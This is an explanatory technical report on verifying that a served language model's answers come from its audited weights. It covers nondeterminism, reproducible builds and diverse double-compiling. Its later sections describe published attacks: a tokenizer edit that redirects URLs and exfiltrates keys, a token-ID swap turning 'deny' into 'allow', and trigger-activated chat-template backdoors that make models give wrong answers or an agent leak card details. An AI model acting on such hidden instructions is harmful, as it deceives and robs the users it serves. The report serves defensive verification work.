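# Verifying that a deployed language model's behaviour comes from its audited weights

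## The steps between a model's weights and its answers

A large language model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. To judge whether a model is safe, evaluators test a particular copy of the weights by putting questions to the model, looking for dangerous abilities and sometimes studying its internal activity. The public uses the model in a different setting, through an app or a programming interface, where other software turns the user's message into numbers, does the arithmetic on particular chips, picks words from the result and sends text back. A change to any of that software can change the answer even if the weights are identical to those the evaluators tested.

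The audited weights are the exact parameter files that an evaluator examined. Their identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes. The serving stack is everything besides the weights that turns a request into an answer. The provider runs the model, and the verifier checks the provider's claim about what it ran.

### One request, step by step

vLLM's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to a popular open-source program for serving models, includes a sample request that will do as an example. It has two messages: a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and a user's question about who won the World Series in 2020. The guide sends it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download.

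Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that every chat model only continues a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments and markers that models work with. A chat template therefore has to turn the conversation into one sequence first. The template is a small program, usually written in the Jinja2 language, that writes out the messages in order, marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that final marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they descend from the same base model. The model developer normally writes the template and ships it with the tokenizer. The host can replace it with one command-line option, and according to vLLM's *Online Serving*, a server with no template returns an error for every chat request.

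The tokenizer then converts the text to integers, using a vocabulary file that also comes from the developer. In Google's Gemma 4, token 105 opens a turn and token 106 closes it. The model receives only these integers, so a tokenizer that produces different integers for the same sentence changes the model's input. A host can cause this by accident, because templates usually write the beginning-of-text marker and some tokenizers add another by default. Hugging Face warns that the duplicate hurts performance.

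The server loads the weights before any request arrives, and they often differ from the weights the developer released. Developers tend to publish weights at 16 bits each, and quantization stores them in fewer bits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes a common scheme in which the quantizer, the program that does the conversion, groups the weights into blocks. It gives each block a scale and each weight a small integer code, so that a weight is roughly its block's scale times its code. With a scale of 0.02, an original weight of 0.1437 becomes code 7 and comes back as 0.14. The quantizer searches for the scale that introduces the least error, sometimes using statistics from running the model on sample text.

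People who run models on their own machines usually get them as a GGUF file, a single file that contains the quantized weights, tokenizer and chat template. Someone other than the model's developer has usually made this file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, and note that the ecosystem relies on community members to produce them. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, includes an optional field for the name of whoever quantized the model. According to the specification, a tokenizer that uses the embedded vocabulary may be less accurate than the original.

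Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a program for serving language models, processes a request. A scheduler groups the request with other people's into a batch, and the GPU runs the batch through the model's layers using kernels, compiled programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Chipmakers and open-source projects write most kernels. The host picks the hardware and may compile the model further for speed. Unless the host names a kernel for the attention step (the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones), vLLM chooses the fastest one compatible with the machine, so the same command may run different code on different GPUs. Some hosts also add a second, smaller model that drafts several tokens ahead for the large model to accept or reject. An audit of the main model does not cover the draft model's weights.

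The last layer produces one score for every entry in the vocabulary, tens of thousands of them or more. These scores are the logits. A sampler turns them into a choice. In the usual recipe, token i gets probability

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is its logit and T is a setting called temperature. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the leading tokens. At temperature zero the sampler simply takes the highest logit, which is greedy decoding. Other settings cut candidates out altogether. "Top-p" keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and a host that wants output in a fixed format can set every disallowed logit to minus infinity.

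By default, vLLM takes its sampling settings from generation_config.json, a file supplied by the model developer, but the host can ignore that file and a request can override its settings. The order of the sampling steps also affects the output. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1, and the settings are temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.6. If the sampler applies temperature first, the leading token rises to 66%, which exceeds the top-p threshold by itself, so it is always chosen. If the sampler applies top-p first, two tokens remain, and the second still has a 26% chance of being chosen. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a post from developers of local-inference software, most configuration formats cannot record this order. GGUF now has a field for it, but many files leave it empty and rely on the default order in llama.cpp,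 the main program for running such files.

Finally, the server converts the chosen token to text, appends the token to the sequence, and runs the model again for the next one. It stops at an end-of-sequence token, a length limit, or a "stop string", which is text that ends the answer and that the server removes from the output. A host's choice of stop strings can therefore cut off an answer that the model would have continued.

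### What a provider can claim

No provider can literally keep a promise that its answers come from the audited weights alone, because running a model also requires other software. A template formats the question, a tokenizer converts it into tokens, kernels carry out the computations with the weights, and a sampler uses the resulting scores to choose each token of the answer.

A verifier can hope to check only that the output follows from the declared inputs and nothing else. The declared inputs are all the files, settings and prompts that the provider says determine the output. For the World Series question, these are the weights, template, tokenizer, quantization method, server version, kernels, type of GPU, sampling settings and any text that the provider adds to the conversation. For the quantization step alone, Liu and Tsai list the inputs that determine the finished file as the original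 weights, the recipe, the calibration statistics, the non-weight parts such as the tokenizer and template, and the environment in which the quantizer ran, down to the compiler and its floating-point options. They propose that whoever converts the weights sign a manifest, a list of hashes and settings that binds the file to those inputs. The provider's list should also include defaults such as the sampler order, because a default left off the list is an undeclared input even if nobody meant to hide it.

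Checking the claim involves three separate questions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A hash is enough to check whether files are the ones that were audited. Developers can already sign the hashes of the files they release, with tools such as Sigstore Model Signing, and anyone who downloads a file can compare its hash with the signed one. This check covers only the files on the signed list, so if the evaluators hashed the weights but not the template, a new template would go unnoticed.

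Quantizing a model changes the file's bytes even when it is done honestly, so a verifier cannot use a hash comparison to check that the new file was faithfully converted from the audited one. A signature from the quantizing party does not help much either because, as Liu and Tsai point out, it shows who made the file, and a dishonest party can validly sign a sabotaged file. To link the new file to the audited one, someone else has to repeat the conversion and compare the results, as with reproducible builds in ordinary software. Compiling a model for a particular chip raises the same difficulty.

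A server can store the audited weights on disk and still send a request to another model or alter the weights in memory. vLLM's interface has a command that loads an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and a development mode with a command that updates the weights of a running server. The documentation warns operators not to expose either in production, but an outside verifier cannot see whether they did. Hashing the files on disk therefore cannot show which weights produced a particular answer. The verifier needs evidence from the run itself, for example from repeating it, testing its outputs statistically, or checking a statement signed by the hardware.

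A backdoor that training put into the weights passes all three checks. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the evaluators never tried that phrase. Even if the provider serves the audited files, the quantizer converts them faithfully, and the server really runs them, the model will still write insecure code when it sees the phrase. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that, under their own protocol, an honest conversion of malicious weights preserves the malicious behaviour. Verification shows that the audit's findings apply to the deployed system, but any flaw in the weights that the audit missed is deployed too. Fogel and colleagues studied the opposite case, a backdoor in the template with the weights untouched, which an audit of the weights cannot find but a check of the serving stack can.

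### Rounding and near-ties

The obvious way to check a run is to repeat it with the same declared inputs and greedy decoding, and see whether it produces the same text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that benchmarks and regression tests rely on this repeatability. In practice, the text often differs because of how computers add numbers.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from an AI company, gives a compact illustration. In the programming language Python,

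(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

where 1e20 is a one followed by twenty zeros. On paper the two sums are equal. But a floating-point number, the format in which computers usually hold fractions, keeps only a fixed number of leading digits along with an exponent that gives its size. Around 1e20, neighbouring numbers in Python's format are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 there changes nothing, and the 0.1 is gone before the subtraction happens. In the second sum the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 survives. Mathematicians call addition associative because the grouping makes no difference; floating-point addition is not associative.

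The same effect occurs in language models with numbers of ordinary size, because the models store numbers with few digits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to the next BF16 number above 1. If each is added to the 1 separately, each rounds away and the total stays at 1. In FP32, the 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

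Computing one logit requires adding thousands of products. A GPU splits that sum among its cores differently depending on the chip, the kernel and even the number of other requests in the batch, and different splits can round differently. Most floating-point nondeterminism comes from unrecorded differences in such conditions, and little of it is random. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical bits each time.

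Such differences usually don't change which token is chosen, because the top token leads by a wide margin, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose token A has a logit of 12.503 and token B has 12.501, a gap of 0.002. On a second machine, rounding lowers A by 0.001 and raises B by 0.0015. B has gained 0.0025 on A, which is more than the gap, so greedy decoding now picks B. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that, in general, the choice flips exactly when some other token gains more on the leader than the leader's original margin over it.

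In one BF16 run reported by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The lead of almost six points in the first run corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.125, which is a single BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

Once one token differs between two runs, the runs continue different texts, because the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. By 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers.

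Longer answers are more likely to diverge. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) treats each token as having a small chance p of differing between two GPUs, so an answer of L tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is one in a thousand, a 500-token answer diverges 39% of the time and a 2,000-token answer 86%. The formula's predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rate, but it explains why long chains of reasoning are hard to repeat.

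Du and colleagues measured how one unrecorded setting, the number format, can change a model's answers. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 school maths problems in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same type of GPU. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical answers. Between formats, 59 of the 100 answers differed, and in 30 of those 59 the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the first token where the answers differed. With a larger Qwen model, 19 of 100 problems changed between right and wrong, although the total score changed by only one point. A verifier who replayed the TinyLlama requests in the wrong format would have found mismatches in most of them, even without any tampering.

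A verifier who compares the log-probabilities of tokens can see more than one who compares only the text, but has to know how much those log-probabilities drift on an honest server. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared several serving programs against a common reference and found that the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens had already drifted while the tokens still matched.

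## Compiler subversion, reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling

Ordinary software has long had a gap like the one between audited weights and a served answer. Reviewers read source code, but computers run an executable, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source. If the compiler adds something to the executable, reviewers won't see it in the source. Software developers have two main ways to check for this, reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling. Both compare bytes, so they depend on honest builders getting the same bytes.

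### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the best-known attack of this kind in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He changed the Unix C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the "login" command and miscompiled it. The resulting program accepted each user's real password and also one that Thompson knew, so he could log in as anyone. At this stage, anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the attack.

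Thompson then added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces of malicious code when compiling it. The C compiler was written in C, so programmers built each new version with the previous one. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the output as the official compiler, and deleted his changes from the source. New compilers built from the clean source still contained the backdoor, and they still compiled clean login source into a program that accepted his password.

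An executable can hold information that its source no longer contains. Thompson's harmless example was "\v", which C programmers write for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. To add this symbol to the compiler, someone has to write the number 11 in the compiler's source and compile it once. The next version of the source can define "\v" as "\v", because the installed compiler already has the number. Thompson's backdoor stayed in the compiler's executable in the same way after it was removed from the source.

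Thompson wrote that he had first read of the possibility in an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system, but could not identify the document. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the first public description to Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 evaluation of Multics. They noted that a trap door in the Multics PL/I compiler could survive recompilation because the compiler was itself written in PL/I.

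Thompson also used the attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug that a more careful attacker would have avoided made the compiler one byte longer each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying code broke, but may never have realised what the code was.

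Simpler attacks on compilers have affected ordinary users. In 2015, attackers persuaded iPhone developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The counterfeit put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, by one security company's estimate. Reviewing the apps' source code would not have revealed the malicious code.

### Repeating the build

The usual defence is to have other people repeat the build and compare hashes. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. Levsen works on reproducible builds for Debian, a free operating system whose users install most of its tens of thousands of software packages already compiled.

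Builds of the same source often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. The most common causes, according to Levsen, are timestamps and build paths. If the build writes the current date or the builder's folder name into the output, two people who compile the same source will get different hashes. To prevent this, developers normalise such details, for example by using a fixed date, removing folder names and sorting lists of files.

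Reproducible-build projects record whatever they can't normalise. When Debian's machines build a package, they produce a .buildinfo file that describes the build environment, including the compiler and library versions. The program rebuilderd uses this file to recreate the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. Levsen counted five or six such rebuilding services for Debian and asked for more, so that users would not have to rely on his alone.

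In May 2026, Levsen's service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in "forky", the Debian release then in preparation, and 98.3% of the packages that are the same on every type of processor. Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, reports 95.4% for 64-bit PCs in a separate test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Also in May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must be reproducible to enter the coming release, and that existing ones must not become less reproducible. Levsen notes that the team can grant exceptions.

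Python packages, which developers use to distribute much of the software for serving language models, do far worse. *No Snake Oil*, by Jens Dietrich and colleagues, studied 12,180 popular releases, as summarised in Reproducible Builds' *July 2026 report* (2026). Two automated rebuilding tools produced files identical to the published ones in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. Many of the differences were harmless. When the researchers normalised the packages before comparing them, they established equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source.

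Builds can also stop being repeatable. The same report describes how Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had previously confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those still matched. The builds that failed usually did so because other software they needed had disappeared. A verifier who expects to recheck a model server years after an audit should therefore keep copies of everything its build used, as well as a list.

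Matching hashes show that nobody tampered with the package after the build or used a different compiler to make it, but not that the compiler itself is free of backdoors. If Debian's C compiler contained Thompson's backdoor, every rebuilder would install that compiler because the .buildinfo file specifies it. Every rebuilt login program would then accept the attacker's password, and all the hashes would still match. Adding more rebuilders would not help, since they would all use the same compiler. Using that compiler to recompile its own source would not help either.

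### Wheeler's test, step by step

Diverse double-compiling brings in a second compiler as a check on the first. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a short message in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the details, proved that it works under stated assumptions and tried it on real compilers. His first subject was tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger and independently written GCC as the second compiler. He had an executable of tcc version 0.9.22 and its source code, and wanted to know whether the two corresponded. The procedure is as follows:

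1. Compile the tcc source with the tcc executable, and check that the output is identical to that executable. This confirms that the tester has the right files and settings, but a subverted compiler can pass too.
2. Compile the tcc source with GCC. The output, called stage 1, is a working copy of tcc whose machine code came from GCC.
3. Compile the tcc source again, this time with stage 1. The output is stage 2.
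4. Compare stage 2 with the original tcc executable, byte for byte.

Stage 1 and the original executable will almost certainly contain different bytes, because GCC and tcc translate C into machine code differently. But both are translations of the tcc source, so they should behave as it specifies and produce the same output when they compile the same program. Step 3 uses stage 1 to compile the source from which the original executable supposedly came, so stage 2 should match the original. If the original contains a self-copying backdoor and GCC does not insert the same one, stage 2 will lack the backdoor and the comparison will fail.

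In general, a compiler's "parent", the compiler that built it, may have different source code, such as an older version's. Write c(s, k) for the output when compiler k compiles source s. Then

stage 1 = c(parent's source, second compiler)

stage 2 = c(source of the compiler under test, stage 1)

and the tester compares stage 2 with the executable under test. With tcc, the two sources were the same.

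Wheeler's first comparison failed, although nobody had attacked tcc. One cause was a bug in how tcc handled 8-bit numbers, which made one copy of the compiler use six-byte instructions where the other used three-byte instructions with the same effect. The other cause was that the compiler stored the floating-point constant 0.0 in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, so the last two could hold any value. When Wheeler changed the tcc source to avoid both problems, stage 2 matched exactly.

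Wheeler also tested a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. It passed the check in step 1 but failed the final comparison, and a listing of the differences revealed code that looked for a login program. He then applied the method to GCC to show that it works for large compilers.

A mismatch between two compilers doesn't show which one is at fault, so Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, started from three. He built a self-copying attack on the compiler for the Go programming language, then used the three-compiler test to detect the attack and identify the compiler that had introduced it.

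### What a match proves

Wheeler's proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler described by the parent's source is deterministic, at least when it compiles the source of the compiler under test. Random numbers, memory addresses and the order in which parallel tasks finish can all change a compiler's output, so its developers have to control them. The second compiler does not have to be deterministic, because nobody compares the bytes it produces.

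The second compiler must translate the parent's source correctly and must not contain a backdoor that affects that translation. It can be slow, and it can have bugs or even malicious code that affect only other programs. The tester can choose it after the attacker has acted, or write a new one, so the attacker has trouble preparing for it. But it has to be truly different from the first compiler. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can rebuild a whole operating system, got identical files on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence, because all three versions could contain the same backdoor.

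The tester also needs the right source code for the compiler and its parent, and a comparison program and computer that don't falsify the result.

If these assumptions hold, a match proves that the executable does what its source code specifies. Someone still has to read the source, because a backdoor written into it would pass the test.

A mismatch proves less than a match. Wheeler showed that stage 2 always matches if the compiler came from the stated source and parent and the other assumptions hold. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one of these conditions is false, but not which one. The cause could be a backdoor, the wrong version of the source, or two uninitialised bytes.

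### What carries over to a language model

Both methods apply directly to the programs in the serving stack. Anyone with the source code of a tokenizer program or model server can try to rebuild it and compare hashes, and diverse double-compiling can check the compiler used for the rebuild. The same checks apply to the compilers that produce GPU kernels and to deep-learning compilers, which turn a whole model into a program for a particular chip. An attacker could also subvert a deep-learning compiler. If a company keeps the source of any of these compilers secret, only the company or someone it trusts with the source can run the checks.

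Checking the model's answers is harder. Wheeler's test allows the first-stage outputs to differ and compares only the second-stage outputs. Giving two inference programs (programs that run a model) the audited weights and the same request, and expecting identical output, is like compiling the tcc source with GCC and with tcc and expecting the two first-stage executables to match.

Stage 2 removes differences in stage 1's bytes because stage 1 is a program, and it affects stage 2 only through what it does when it runs. Two versions of stage 1 with different bytes but the same behaviour therefore lead to the same result. In inference, each layer of the model calculates with the numbers from the layer before. A small rounding difference can shrink or grow between layers, but no step reliably removes it, and it can still decide a near-tie between tokens.

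Even a second stage would help only if both programs followed the same precise specification. Wheeler gives the example of a short C program that reads a whole number, adds one and prints the result. The compiled program must print 6 when given 5, but its output for 2,147,483,648 can differ between correct compilers because the C standard guarantees only a much smaller range of whole numbers. Wheeler's remedy is to specify a stricter language, such as C with whole numbers of at least 64 bits.

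A model's mathematical description is also too imprecise. It includes sums of thousands of products but doesn't specify the order of addition. Different orders can round to different totals, as in the BF16 example from Yuan and colleagues, yet two inference programs that add in different orders both satisfy the description. In Wheeler's terms, they are not two translations of one program, because each follows a different specification. If their answers differ, a verifier can't tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering.

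Giving both parties the same inference source code doesn't fully solve the problem, because compilers can change the rounding too. Many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001. Compilers differ in whether they combine the operations by default, and this setting alone can change the bytes of a quantized file. As Liu and Tsai point out, developers can't normalise such a difference as they would a timestamp, because it is in the weights themselves. They have to record the environment exactly or choose settings that make it irrelevant.

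A match also covers fewer cases for a model than for a compiler. Wheeler compares the whole executable, so one successful test applies to every program the compiler compiles. A verifier who repeats a request to a model checks only the answer to that request. A server that changes its output whenever a certain phrase appears would pass the check on every request without that phrase.

Some parts of the serving stack can still meet Wheeler's conditions. Chat templates and tokenizers work with characters and whole numbers, so a complete specification gives one correct list of token IDs for each conversation. The specification must cover details such as whether to add a beginning-of-text marker. Two independently written tokenizers should then agree exactly. If they don't, one has a bug, the files or settings differ, or someone has tampered with something. Greedy decoding also meets the conditions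 if both samplers receive identical logits and break ties the same way.

Many file conversions are also exact. Splitting a weight file into parts or repacking it in another format need not change any numbers. Converting BF16 weights to FP32 loses nothing, because FP32 can represent every BF16 value. Quantization rounds the weights, so other people can reproduce its result bit for bit only if they have the same inputs and do the arithmetic the same way.

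The main calculation can meet the conditions if the declared inputs fix the arithmetic completely. They have to specify the number format, the order of every addition, when to round and whether to combine multiplication with addition. They also have to specify how to calculate functions such as the exponential, since different software libraries can produce results that differ in the last digit. Two correct programs will then produce bit-for-bit identical results, even on different chips or when one of them is software that imitates a GPU. Fixing the arithmetic usually makes the calculation slower, because a kernel that must add in a fixed order can't always divide the work in the way that best suits the chip.

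## Edited tokenizers and chat templates

Chat templates and tokenizers are the parts of the serving stack that outsiders can check most exactly. They are also among the easiest to attack, because anyone with a copy of the files can edit them as text. For a conversation c, the answer that a user receives is

answer = D(M(E(C(c))))

Here C is the chat template, E is the tokenizer's encoder, M is the model with its sampler, and D is the tokenizer's decoder, which turns the new token IDs back into text. An audit of the weights covers only part of M. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on C, E and D that leave M unchanged.

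### One changed string in a tokenizer

Most open models keep their vocabulary in a tokenizer.json file, which pairs each string with a token ID. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a demonstration from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed one string in this file for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Phi-4 writes a web address such as https://example.com as token 4172 for "https", token 1684 for "://", and then the tokens for the site's name. Divyanshu replaced the string for token 1684 with a longer one that sends the request to an attacker's server and passes the intended address along with it. The weights are unchanged, and for the same prompt the model produces the same logits and predicts the same token IDs, but the decoded text now contains the attacker's address. If a program opens the link, the attacker's server can log the request, fetch the real page and return it, so nothing seems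 to be missing.

Divyanshu made two other edits of the same kind. One turned a harmless shell command into a destructive one. The other added a second call to each of the model's tool calls, which are structured requests that another program carries out. The second call sent passwords and keys to the attacker. The attack also works on GGUF files, which store the vocabulary in their metadata. Fine-tuning does not rebuild a model's vocabulary, so any model fine-tuned from a tampered copy inherits the edit.

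The altered text can reveal the attack, because the server feeds it back to the model as part of the conversation. After the shell-command edit, the model generated a reply telling the user that it had run the destructive command. For the web-address edit, Divyanshu suggests that the attacker's server could return hidden instructions for the model to mention only the site's name.

A verifier who repeats the request and compares token IDs or logits will find a perfect match. To catch the edit, the verifier has to decode a record of the original IDs with the developer's own vocabulary and compare the result with the text the user received. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, an earlier post from the company's security team, warns that logs of input and output text alone may not reveal this kind of tampering.

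NVIDIA's main example is an attack on the encoder. In the tokenizer for BERT, an older language model, the word "deny" has the ID 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If an attacker edits the tokenizer file so that "deny" also has the ID 3499, the model will receive the tokens for "allow all unauthorized users" when a user types "deny all unauthorized users". Common tokenizer software accepts the edited file because it doesn't require each string to have its own ID. A verifier who replays the request from the provider's token IDs would also miss this attack, so the replay has to start from the user's raw text.

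### Instructions hidden in a chat template

A chat template is a program, so an attacker can add an instruction that takes effect only under certain conditions. Fogel and colleagues tested this with templates in GGUF files. If T is the original template, T′ the edited one, m the conversation and p the attacker's instruction, then

T′(m) = p + T(m) if the latest user message contains a trigger phrase

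T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

The edited template inserts the attacker's instruction p as a system message, ahead of any instructions from the host. Developers train models to give system messages priority, so the model treats p as authoritative. The edit takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

Fogel and colleagues tried the attack on eighteen open models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, ranging from about 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The trigger was "please answer precisely", which a user might easily type, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: the original or the edited template, with or without the trigger. This design separates the effect of the phrase from the effect of the edit.

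Average accuracy fell from 90% with the original template and no trigger to 15% with the edited template and the trigger. The trigger alone or the edited template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

The effect varied between models. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B fell only from 90% to 67.6%. Models that scored well on instruction-following tended to be easier to exploit, but the study does not establish that better instruction-following was the cause.

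The researchers repeated the test with three of the models on four inference programs. These are the accuracy figures for Mistral-7B:

| Program | Original template, no trigger | Original template, trigger | Edited template, no trigger | Edited template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 85.8% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 2.6% |
| Ollama | 87.0% | 88.4% | 86.2% | 3.6% |
| vLLM | 85.0% | 86.4% | 83.8% | 2.8% |
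| SGLang | 87.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 2.0% |

Switching programs is no defence, because all four run the template before the model receives the prompt. The table also shows why a verifier should compare templates directly. Without the trigger, the original and edited templates produce the same prompt, yet their scores in vLLM differ by 1.2 points, or six questions out of 500. The edit can't have caused that difference, which is probably due to rounding. From the scores alone, a verifier could not tell this harmless difference from a small effect of tampering, but comparing the templates would immediately reveal the extra lines.

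In another test, the hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web address in answers. The models never did so without the trigger. With it, they included a visible address 90% of the time on average, and an address hidden in an HTML comment 81% of the time.

The attack also worked on agents, models that act through other software. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a template that triggered when card-number and security-code fields appeared at checkout. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

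Existing defences against prompt injection did little against attacks that used an edited chat template. These defences try to stop the model from obeying hostile instructions in outside text, such as web pages and emails, but an edited template puts its instruction in the system message, where the defences don't apply. One defence reduced the attack's success rate against a Mistral agent from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

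The researchers also uploaded edited files to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Its scanners, which check for malware and unsafe code, did not flag them because the edit uses only ordinary template commands. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an app for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

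### A survey of published templates

Fogel and colleagues made their own edited files. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey from the data-analysis company Splunk, looked for similar edits in the files that people download. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models. Hodgkinson's scanner fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to read the metadata without downloading gigabytes of weights.

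Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left about 1,200 distinct records, and further grouping left about 50 templates worth reading. Hodgkinson found nothing malicious in them and called template poisoning a plausible but currently unexploited risk.

The survey also compared the template shown on each model's page with the one inside the file. Many mismatches were differences of style or came from people adapting a model to a different program. A matching template is weak evidence of safety, because whoever uploads a model controls both the page and the file, so an attacker could put the same edited template in both. The template that the model's original developer published is a better reference.

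### Comparing the text exactly

A provider can reasonably blame rounding for a small change in a logit, but not for a changed template or a different token ID for the same text, because templates and tokenizers need no floating-point arithmetic.

To check a template, the verifier first extracts it from the deployed file. A GGUF file stores the default template in the metadata field tokenizer.chat_template. According to NobodyWho, some models have additional templates, such as one for conversations that use tools, so the verifier has to extract all of them.

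The next step is to canonicalise the text, putting it in a standard form so that irrelevant differences in storage don't affect the hash. For example, a JSON file can store the letter "é" directly or as an escape code, and the verifier should decode both to the same character. But the verifier should keep any differences that can change the prompt. Extra spaces inside a Jinja command make no difference, while spaces and line breaks outside the commands can become part of the prompt. A verifier who removed all the spaces could give the same hash to two templates that send different text to the model.

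Vocabularies also need to be converted to a common format. NVIDIA's BERT example lists each string with its ID, whereas a GGUF file lists the strings in order of ID. The verifier can convert both to a list of ID-string pairs. The tokenizer's rules matter too, including those for splitting text and for merging short fragments into longer ones.

The verifier then hashes the canonical text and compares the result with the hash of the developer's original. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this for the templates in two GGUF files. If the hashes differ, the tool lists the added and removed lines. A company can run it automatically and block any model whose template doesn't match.

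Comparing the source text is much more reliable than testing the template on sample conversations, because an edited template produces the correct prompt whenever the trigger is absent, and the verifier doesn't know the trigger. A scanner for suspicious code could flag templates that search the user's message for a phrase and then add a system instruction, but Fogel and colleagues point out that an attacker could encode the phrase or split up the code to avoid detection. An exact comparison would still detect the disguised code as a change.

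Testing the decoder can be nearly as good as comparing files. A vocabulary has a fixed number of entries, so the verifier can decode every ID and compare the results with the developer's list. This would expose the edit to token 1684.

The encoder accepts any text, so nobody can test every input. llama.cpp's developers use a single test string to identify how a tokenizer splits text. Their maintenance script, available in Debian as *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py*, encodes a string of awkward cases such as emoji, repeated spaces, long runs of digits and several writing systems. It then hashes the resulting token IDs. The program that converts models to GGUF stops if the hash isn't on its list of known hashes.

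This check is meant to catch compatibility problems and would not stop an attacker. The test string does not contain "://", and the check never decodes anything, so the edit to token 1684 would not change the hash. A verifier looking for tampering has to compare the whole vocabulary and set of rules with the originals.

### Running two tokenizers

Even with the right files, the tokenizer program may have a bug or a backdoor. A verifier can look for one by running a second, independently written tokenizer on the same strings and comparing the results.

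OpenVINO, a toolkit from Intel, includes its own tokenizer software, and its developers publish comparisons with Hugging Face's. The two programs' outputs matched in all 1,319 tests of WordPiece tokenizers, which BERT uses, and in 99.24% of 4,717 tests of byte-pair encoding, which is common in language models. The match rate was 95.22% for Unigram tokenizers and 82.65% for tokenizers based on OpenAI's tiktoken library.

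Some of the differences come from settings. According to OpenVINO's documentation, its tiktoken-based decoders leave extra spaces unless the user changes an option. Results also vary widely between models. The programs' outputs matched on every test for Llama 3 8B Instruct, but on only 65% of tests for GLM-4-9B-Chat.

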